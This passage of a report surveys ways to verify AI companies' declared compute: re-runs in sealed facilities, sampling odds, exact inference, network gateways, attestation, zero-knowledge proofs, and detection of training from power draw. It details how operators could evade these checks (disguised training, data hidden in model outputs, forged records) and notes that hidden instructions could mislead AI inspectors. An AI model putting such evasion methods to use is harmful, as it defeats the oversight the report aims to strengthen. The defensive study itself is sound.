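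A proper test would give several experts and an AI classifier the same project records and compare their labels. The raw rate of agreement could be misleading. If two experts each put 90 percent of projects under capabilities, they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement on 86 percent would be only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Even a fairly accurate classifier could distort the estimate of a company's capabilities compute. Suppose it misses 10 percent of capabilities compute and wrongly flags 10 percent of everything else. A company that used 15 percent of its compute for capabilities would get a reading of 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 22 percent. An auditor who knew the two error rates could calculate the true 15 percent from that reading.

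The correction fails if the company learns what the classifier overlooks. The company could then word its records so that the classifier missed half of its capabilities work. If it used 30 percent of its compute for capabilities, the classifier's reading would be 22 percent, which the auditor would correct to 15. To prevent this, human auditors would have to keep measuring the classifier's error rates on the company's own jobs by reading a random sample in full, without telling the company which jobs they had chosen.

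## Checking that declared computing is what really ran

An auditor who picks an entry from a company's log still has to establish that it is true. A company could record a secret training run as work for customers, invent matching transcripts and keep every total consistent. The most direct test is to rerun part of the recorded work and see whether the result matches. The company will want to avoid handing over its models or its customers' data, and the auditor will not want to rely on the company's machines.

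### One request from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how rival states could check that declared computing is what really ran. It assumes that the operator would cheat, and the verifier would steal secrets, if either expected to get away with it.

The system relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files of any size. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or find a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give the verifier the hash of a model, a program or an answer while keeping the contents secret. If the operator later presents a different file, the hashes won't match.

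Suppose a customer uploads a contract and asks a model to summarise it:

1. The request enters the data centre over an optical fibre. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, calculates hashes of everything that goes in or out, including the contract and the summary.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate fibre. A glass splitter gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
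3. The operator keeps the original traffic. It also writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request and the model, software and chips that handled it.
4. Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including one from this request. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
5. The facility holds at least three sets of computers, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes and runs the model on the contract again.
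6. The computers compare the new summary with the recorded one. A short verdict leaves the facility only if all three sets agree.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the new summary differs from the old one, the manifest may be wrong, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the operator may have run something else. The two sides then have to investigate, as they do if the three sets of computers produce different results.

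Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which may contain hidden modifications. The draft proposes having a small, simple computer send the contract to the fast chip but withhold the recorded summary, because a tampered chip that received the summary could return it without doing the work.

An auditor in the company's own country might not need all this. It could choose entries at random and watch the staff rerun them on the company's chips, though it would have to trust the software on those chips.

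A matching summary shows which model processed which text, but not whether the text came from a customer or from the company's researchers. The draft would therefore let AI inspectors read the records inside the facility. It cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which the inspector can reveal very little because it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Instructions hidden in the files could still mislead the inspector.

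### How many checks are enough

The odds work as they do for spot checks of serial numbers. If a share f of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Entries checked (n) | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
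| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The size of the log doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as informative for a company with a billion requests as for one with a million. Repeating the checks raises the chance of catching an operator that falsifies one entry in 10,000, from 26 percent after one day of 3,000 checks to 95 percent after ten such days.

Falsely declaring even a small share of a large fleet's computing can matter. If the fleet has a million H100-equivalents, 0.1 percent is equivalent to 1,000 H100s, enough to exceed the EU AI Act's compute threshold within a year.

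The formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds for the next. This is nearly true if the log is much larger than the sample. In a small log, checking different entries each time catches slightly more than the formula predicts, so the error is harmless.

Clustering of false requests is a more serious problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers checking 50 batches of 64 requests, where a batch is a group that the chips process together. It counts these as 3,200 independent checks, which would give a 96 percent chance of detecting falsification if 0.1 percent of requests are false. But if the operator falsifies whole batches, the 64 requests in each batch are either all true or all false, so there are only 50 independent checks and the chance of detection falls to 5 percent.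 To restore the 96 percent chance, the verifier would have to take each of its 3,200 requests from a different batch.

The formula also fails if the operator can predict the verifier's choices, or if the entries differ greatly in size. A month-long training run could be one entry among millions, so the verifier has to divide it into short segments or sample in proportion to compute. The formula holds only if every check of a false entry exposes it. If only half do, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

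### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change a word in an AI model's answer.

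If a verifier tolerates small differences, the operator has an excuse for a false entry and can also send secret messages by choosing among answers that would all pass.

Cankaya found that most of these differences are predictable. He ran ordinary, unmodified software on several types of Nvidia chip, and repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as he kept five things the same:

- the type of chip
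- the exact model, including the number format of its weights
- the way the chips divide the work
- the software versions
- the batch size

Different chips of the same type also gave identical results. The exceptions came from routines in which parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In his tests, only some models with weights compressed to whole numbers used such routines. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the operator would have to log one extra number at each step. A re-run would then fail the check unless it matched exactly.

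However, the record must be complete, because updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the values inside a model by 1 to 5 percent.

The rounding can also help the verifier find hidden work. If an operator secretly adds its own requests to a customer's batch, the larger batch may change the last digits of the customer's result. However, once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the stage that processes the prompt. Some developers also use software that gives the same result at any batch size, which removes this evidence.

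Cankaya's tests cover only inference on Nvidia chips. Training more often uses routines whose results depend on the order of operations, although developers can replace these with predictable ones and some already do.

The checks could require little computing. Running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens through a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 at 40 percent of its top speed can do in less than three hours. If the requests come from different batches, the verifier has to fill the other 63 places in each batch with dummy text to reproduce the rounding. That could take 64 times as much arithmetic, or about seven H100s running for a day.

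A verifier without suitable chips could imitate the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. Cankaya wrote a program that does this, and in one test on part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. He estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for a day's 3,200 checks, and that imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000-fold. That figure may assume a fuller imitation of the chip, but if it applied here, the verifier would need about 30,000 processors.

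### Why honest totals can differ

Re-runs test the declared work, but they can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the verifier adds up the operations in all the declared jobs and compares the total with an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), for instance, bases this estimate on the electric current the chips drew. The two totals may differ even when the operator is honest, because chips often do the same calculation twice.

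Training a network involves a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. These take up a lot of memory, so engineers often delete them and recalculate them when needed. The forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass about 4, for a total of about 6. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total to about 8.

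Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 8 × 10²⁴ if repeated operations are counted. A ceiling of 7 × 10²⁴ would allow the run only if they were excluded, so the rule has to specify whether they count. An operator could also exploit the difference by claiming to repeat the forward pass, storing the intermediate results instead, and using a quarter of its computing for something else. The verifier would need the operator to declare which calculations it repeats, and could then test the claim by running a short segment with the same settings and measuring its speed and memory use.

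### Snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show an inspector how it produced those weights. A secret run would leave snapshots that matched none of the developer's records.

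The inspector could test the records by repeating the training from one snapshot to the next and comparing the results. Repeating ten segments out of a thousand would add about 1 percent to the computing. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might forge records that pass this test without having done the training. They list better tests for such forgeries as an open research problem.

### Watching and limiting the network

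A network tap at the edge of a data centre can record everything that passes through the cables, but the operator may hide messages in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that removes many of the hiding places. It overwrites the parts of each packet that an operator could choose freely, using random numbers that both sides help generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries little information.

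The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs would close most of this gap. Operators could also send messages by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but the designers estimate this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

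A thousand bits a day is far too little to smuggle out a model, but it may be plenty for smuggling out research results. The useful result of an experiment can be a single bit, such as which of two training methods worked better. The gateway prevents large results from leaving the data centre, but not secret work inside it. It is therefore better suited to catching an operator that secretly trains a model for use elsewhere than one that secretly runs experiments.

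The operator also needs protection from the verifier. If each hash covered a single token in a standard message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. With a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, it could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or calculating each hash over many packets.

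Taps inside the data centre could reveal more of the work being done. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests dividing inference clusters into pods of a few hundred chips and tapping the links around each pod. It also describes memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data, then demands random pieces of it at short notice. An operator that had used the space for a secret model could not answer in time. Filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and the pod could do little else during that time.

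Another approach is to limit the bandwidth between pods, so that the chips can serve customers but can't easily train a large model together. Cankaya and colleagues credit Scher and Thiergart with exploring this. According to the gateway designers' figures, a pod of 256 chips sends out about 100 megabytes per second when it wraps every token in a 200-byte message. If several pods under that limit tried to train a 100-billion-parameter model, exchanging one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter would take 33 minutes, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.

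A run like INTELLECT-1, with 38 minutes between updates, might still fit under the limit. Sending each token as just a four-byte number would allow a limit 50 times lower, and each exchange would then take about 27 hours. Even the lower limit would not stop research within a single pod. At 40 percent of top speed, 256 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

### Signed records from the chip

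Attestation moves the check into the chip. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software can record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip, so the verifier can detect any later change. Secure boot would have to stay on permanently, because otherwise the operator could switch it off for secret work. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an agreed program use encrypted data without revealing the data to anyone. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

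*Beyond Training* (2026) rates attestation of inference as a near-term option, although AI companies do not offer it through the interfaces their customers use. In principle, attestation could give the most precise evidence, because other methods have to infer from outside what a chip did.

It also requires the most trust in the chip. If someone extracts the secret key or finds a flaw in the approved software, the chip can sign false records. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. In 2026, researchers broke more attestation schemes. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

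### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the data. An operator could use one to show that the model matching one hash produced the summary matching another. The verifier would not need the contract or a sealed facility.

The proofs take far more computing than the original work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests were false. According to the draft, each proof would take ten times as much computing for a model 100 times larger,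 if zkLLM's trend continues that far.

These systems calculate with whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. Nobody has yet shown how to include the rounding in a practical proof for a large model. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. Like a re-run, a proof covers only the work the operator declared.

### Cost, readiness and trust

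The methods differ most in what the verifier has to take on trust:

| Method | Extra cost | Readiness | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-runs in a sealed facility | MIRI draft's target: under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Working draft; researchers have shown exact re-runs for inference only | Its own computers and the guards around the site |
| Training snapshots | Storage and repeated segments | Proposal; forged records remain a problem | Chip firmware |
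| Gateway at the data centre's edge | Storage under 1% of the data centre's cost, by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate | Parts exist; the full device is only a concept | That no other channel leads out of the building |
| Taps between individual chips | Up to one device per chip | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware, according to Baker and colleagues; one such design, FlexHEG, is at an early stage, according to Ansari | The makers of the taps and the guards |
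| Limits on links | Less freedom to switch chips between jobs | Proposal | The wiring and network equipment |
| Attestation | Low on suitable chips, very high if they need replacing | On sale, but with known weaknesses | The chip's designer, factory and secret key |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet for 11,000 proofs a day on a small model | Demonstrated on models of up to 13 billion parameters | The mathematics, and the taps that supplied the hashes |

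Physical security is a weak point for most of these methods. An operator could bypass a tap with a hidden radio transmitter or a signal sent down a power line. The MIRI draft considers it unrealistic to block such channels completely and aims to use shielding and electronic noise to keep them below a few thousand bits per second. That would still be enough to transmit the results of small experiments.

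Much of the recent design work also depends on one researcher. Cankaya wrote the MIRI draft and the study of exact re-runs and is lead author of the gateway design, so the three do not independently support one another. Interest in the field is growing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss re-runs, zero-knowledge proofs and related methods. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, using a single server in place of the data centre. Security specialists would then have to try to smuggle data past it.

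## What electricity use reveals

A verifier can clamp a power meter around the cable that feeds a data centre without touching the operator's chips or software. The total energy used limits how much computing the site can have done, and the way the power varies from second to second can show whether the chips were training a model. Researchers tested both measures in 2026. The total gave only a loose limit on computing. The second-to-second pattern was much better at exposing training, but it has been tested only on small numbers of chips and in simulations.

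### From megawatts to operations

The energy balance works like this:

operations done = (metered energy − cooling and other overhead) × operations per joule

A hypothetical site draws a steady 100 megawatts. Cooling, power conversion and lighting use 20 megawatts, and the other 80 run 100,000 H100-equivalents at 800 watts each. At 40 percent of top speed, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹¹ per joule. The site does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year.

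If the meter at a 100-megawatt site reads 1 percent too low, it misses 1 megawatt, enough to run and cool 1,000 chips. In a year, those chips could do 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU AI Act's threshold for a single model.

A poor estimate of overhead could let an operator hide more chips. If the verifier allows 25 megawatts for cooling and other overhead but the operator needs only 20, the spare 5 megawatts could run about 5,000 chips. A second meter on the supply to the computer halls would remove most of this uncertainty.

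Replacing old chips can also mislead the verifier, because newer ones do more work per joule. If the operator of the 100-megawatt site replaced a tenth of its chips with new ones that used the same total power but were twice as efficient, the site would gain the output of 10,000 H100s with no change in electricity use. The verifier therefore has to know which chips are in the building to infer much about computing output from a meter reading.

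### How much work a perfect meter could miss

The number of operations per joule also varies on a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a difference of about 25 times.

Most of the difference came from the number format, because calculating with longer numbers switches more transistors. Changing the format alone altered the energy per operation 13.5-fold, and changing the values in the calculation altered it nearly twofold. Energy also rises with the square of the voltage. The team could not control the voltage on its machine, but estimates that varying it would add another factor of about 1.5. An operator controls all three, and a meter outside the chip can't measure any of them separately.

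This gives a dishonest operator some slack. The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including honest work with expensive data. If the declared work actually used less, the operator could spend the difference on something else. Two limits apply to the hidden work, and the smaller one counts:

- Energy: hidden operations per second ≤ (declared operations per second × range of energy per declared operation + range of idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation
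- Time: hidden operations per second ≤ share of time left free × the chip's top speed

In the worst case, the operator declares work that uses 42 percent of the A100's capacity in a 16-bit number format. The chip's top speed in that format is 312 trillion operations a second, so the declared work is 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the power needed for the declared work could vary by 143 watts. The idle power could vary by another 41 watts. The operator could use these 184 watts to run 361 trillion hidden operations a second in a shorter format that uses 0.51 picojoules per operation. That is 116 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity, and the declared work would leave the chip just enough time to do it.

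Perhaps no single schedule can reach all these extremes at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of real jobs that used the same energy, one with hidden work and one without, and were able to hide up to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

The limit tightens as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity |
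|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work uses, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost as much as those of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use the whole time, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 5.9% |

The drop to 34 percent depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which is tied to its voltage, and no method of checking clock speed from outside is ready for use. Without it, the limit stays near 100 percent. The drop to 7.1 percent rests partly on an assumption. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless, so the team also measured one layer of an open language model working on real text. Each operation there used at least 2.53 picojoules, but other useful work might use less.

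The team does not extend these limits to a whole data centre, where the operator could also choose how to spread the work among chips. If the 5.9 percent applied to all 100,000 chips in the example, the operator could hide work equal to the full output of 5,900 of them, far more than a 1 percent metering error could hide. A verifier would therefore gain more from further information about what the chips were doing than from a better meter.

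Total electricity use is more useful for checking a claim that chips were idle. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in the tests, while a busy one draws about 370. If a company says 7 percent of its chips are spares and keeps them in separate racks, a meter on those racks would quickly show whether the chips were in heavy use. The check is weaker if the idle chips are scattered among busy ones.

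### On-site power and reporting rules

Grid records leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself. The data firm Cleanview counted at least 46 data centres that do this, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*. Crusoe, a company that builds data centres for OpenAI, is using gas turbines based on aircraft engines at its site in Abilene, Texas, which needs 1.2 gigawatts. Meta plans to power a site in El Paso with more than 800 small mobile turbines.

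An auditor of such a site would need a meter on every generator, or would have to estimate electricity use from gas purchases. The estimate would be less accurate because the electricity produced from a given amount of gas depends on the generator's efficiency. If the auditor knew the efficiency only to within 5 percent, the operator of the 100-megawatt site could hide 5 megawatts.

A mandatory national survey of data centres' energy use is still a proposal in the United States. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics arm, tried to survey cryptocurrency miners under emergency powers. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers* reports that it stopped after two mining companies sued. In March 2026 the agency began voluntary pilot surveys of data centres instead. According to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies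 to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*, it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling.

On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would have 1,400 respondents and that the public can comment until January 26, 2027. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027 and include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. It also describes a rule for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The rule, approved by the federal energy regulator, makes utilities enter customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register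 of large loads.

The survey would cover much smaller sites than satellite searches can reliably find. But it relies on operators to report their own sites, and an operator hiding a data centre would not report it. The register is harder to evade because utilities do the reporting, although it would miss sites below 50 megawatts and power generated on site.

An annual electricity total is also too coarse to check a fortnightly compute report, and it can't show which of a building's tenants used the power. Malaysia's planned law would come closer to providing the data for an energy balance, because it covers both electricity use and GPU imports.

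### Why training has a rhythm

Large training runs make a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second because the chips work in sync. In each training step, every chip uses a lot of power to process its part of the data and calculate how the model should change. The chips then use less power while they exchange results so that they all apply the same update. The next step can't begin until the slowest chip has finished.

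*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle by Ko and Zhu. In that model, the calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

Chips running inference don't share this rhythm, because the serving software constantly adds and removes requests and new prompts arrive at irregular times. The difference grows with the number of chips. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts and rise and fall together, the site's power changes by 1 megawatt. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical variation is √10,000 × 100 watts, or 10 kilowatts.

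The rhythm almost disappears on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. On one busy A100, it changed power draw by only a few watts. Tests on single chips instead look for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, which happens in training but not in inference. Memory speed limits the update, so the processors do less work during it.

### Tests on individual chips

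The simplest source of readings is the chip's own sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, and built a classifier that distinguished training from the rest with 98.2 percent accuracy. On types of chip absent from its training data, the classifier was at least 99.4 percent accurate for undisguised work.

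They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. For each test, they left one family of disguises out of the training data and measured how often the classifier caught that family. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several chips at once, but it did much worse when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Those disguises fooled the earlier version up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier still caught only 43 to 87 percent of the ones it had not seen.

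False alarms would also be a nuisance when many chips are monitored. The classifier mislabelled about 3 percent of readings from permitted work as training, so a company with 10,000 chips serving customers could expect around 300 false flags in each round of readings.

A bigger weakness is that the sensor readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the method needs protected sensors, signed data and secure monitoring software. These protections would bring back the problem of trusting the chip.

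In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, so their measurements did not rely on the chip's software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

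They also recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the other, a disguised form of LoRA, 48 to 88 percent of the time. LoRA is a light kind of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Adding a rule that checked for the dip during the update raised the detection rate for disguised LoRA to at least 98 percent.

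The models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and each ran on one chip. The inference recordings covered prompt processing but not the word-by-word generation of answers, which takes up much of a real service's time.

### Comparing the chip with a recording of permitted work

A verifier could record what permitted work looks like and flag anything different, instead of learning to recognise training. It would then not need examples of every possible disguise. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying chip activity from power use alone would probably be difficult if a determined state were trying to evade detection. They thought temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples.

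Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. His probe picked up changes in the current rather than its total, so the test relied only on the pattern. The permitted activities were processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

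He also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of permitted inference. The detector found all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but only 28 minutes of that was inference and the rest was idle. That was too little inference to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour in normal service.

The method depends on the reference recording, which can be wrong in two ways. The first is that inspectors leave out some permitted work, which then usually sets off constant alarms when the operator does it. When the reference lacked idle time, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. These false alarms are a nuisance, but they make the error easy to notice.

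The more dangerous error is to include training in the recordings of permitted work, because it produces no extra alarms. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in a set of permitted recordings would exceed it. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set, training made up about 5 percent of the total, and the threshold rose. The detector then missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no more false alarms than before. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because the detector still flagged more than 99 percent of it. Kimpson recommends that verifiers watch the operator during the recording and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

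A recording from a single day is also not enough, because in one of Kimpson's checks it led to alarms on 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. His model had only 168 million parameters, while a real company would have to record every model and every pattern of customer demand.

Classifiers may be even harder to move from one setting to another. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on his own recordings, made on the same type of chip. One flagged all of the permitted prompt processing as training. The other did not flag most of it, but missed the best-hidden training run completely.

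### A meter for a whole data centre

A verifier may be unable to put a probe on each of 100,000 chips, but could install one meter where power enters the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this approach with simulated readings, because companies keep power measurements from large sites secret. Each simulated site ran one dominant job, either training or inference, and several smaller training jobs.

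The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team borrowed a method that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest variation without jumping far between frequencies.
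4. Flag the five minutes as training if the path's score is higher than 99 percent of the scores from simulated inference.

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 percent of them, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. A simpler search for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

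The meter can be an ordinary one, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Monthly bills and annual surveys are therefore no use for this check, however accurate their totals.

### The cost of hiding the rhythm

The team then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The method still caught at least 95 percent of the runs at 43 of those settings. Only large variations in the amount of work per step hid most of the five-minute windows, and the team found two versions of this disguise that did so. Neither reduces the number of words the chips process per second, but both make the model learn less from each word. In a small real training run, the team measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same quality:

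| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute needed | 267% | 93% |

Longer monitoring catches more disguised runs because small differences add up. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site running only permitted work would get about three flags a day. A disguised run flagged in 7 percent of windows would get about 20, which is hard to attribute to chance. But a few runs were flagged in only 1 or 2 percent of windows, and the test would probably never have caught most of the 13 percent that were still undetected after a day. Its false-alarm rate for a whole run was about 0.1 percent.

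Gargiulo and Kulp instead measured how much their disguises slowed training, and found a 28 to 69 percent loss of speed. A run slowed that much takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, which in the table's terms is roughly 40 to 230 percent more compute.

With a 93 percent increase, a run that needed 10,000 chips would need 19,300 to finish in the same time. This would strain a small hidden cluster. A company that had declared 100,000 chips as serving customers might have enough to spare, but it would have to explain why so many of them brought in no revenue. The 93 percent figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Better settings reduced it to 81 percent, and a company with strong engineers might reduce it further.

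A large enough battery system between the chips and the meter could hide the rise and fall in power use without slowing the training, although the operator would have to pay for the equipment and for the energy lost in each cycle. Some companies may install storage for legitimate reasons, because rapid swings in power cause problems for the grid. The verifier could respond by placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would charge and discharge in time with the training.

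### What the rhythm doesn't reveal

The simulated readings are less reliable for inference. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but they had no model of inference, so the team built its own and has not compared it with a real site. The 1 percent false-alarm rate holds only if real customer traffic resembles the simulated traffic. The team also did not test training runs whose chips work out of step or whose rhythm falls outside the search range.

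Other processes can produce a power rhythm similar to that of training. The power controls on an A100 created one at about 0.3 to 0.45 cycles a second, and large batches of inference that start and finish together might produce one too. A verifier could list these rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list could make its training match one of them.

Even a correct detection doesn't show whether the training was for safety or capabilities. Kimpson's detector reacted just as strongly to a run that discarded all its updates, and so trained nothing, as to real training. Nor can a run's size be established from metered electricity, because it has to be estimated from total energy, which only loosely limits the amount of computing.

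This makes the signal more useful for some pacing rules than for others. In a complete pause, any large training run would be a violation. Under a 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D, a developer may train models, and the auditor has to find out how much compute it uses. The developer could reserve whole buildings for customers and meter their electricity, so that a power pattern typical of training would need to be explained. But it could still use such a building to run coding agents for its own researchers, which would draw power much like serving customers does.

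## Auditing capital spending and contracts

A company's chip orders, building leases and power contracts are evidence of what it plans to do a year or more ahead, while a power meter shows what its chips are doing now. Professional auditors already check many of these records, though not to find out how fast companies are developing AI.

### Contracts as evidence of plans

The best current example is Anthropic, whose prospectus has been public since October 26, 2026. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a larger total that includes leases and later deals. Of that larger total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, and about half falls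 due after 2030. The $70.7 billion matters most for judging Anthropic's speed next year, and is about 1.8 times the company's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

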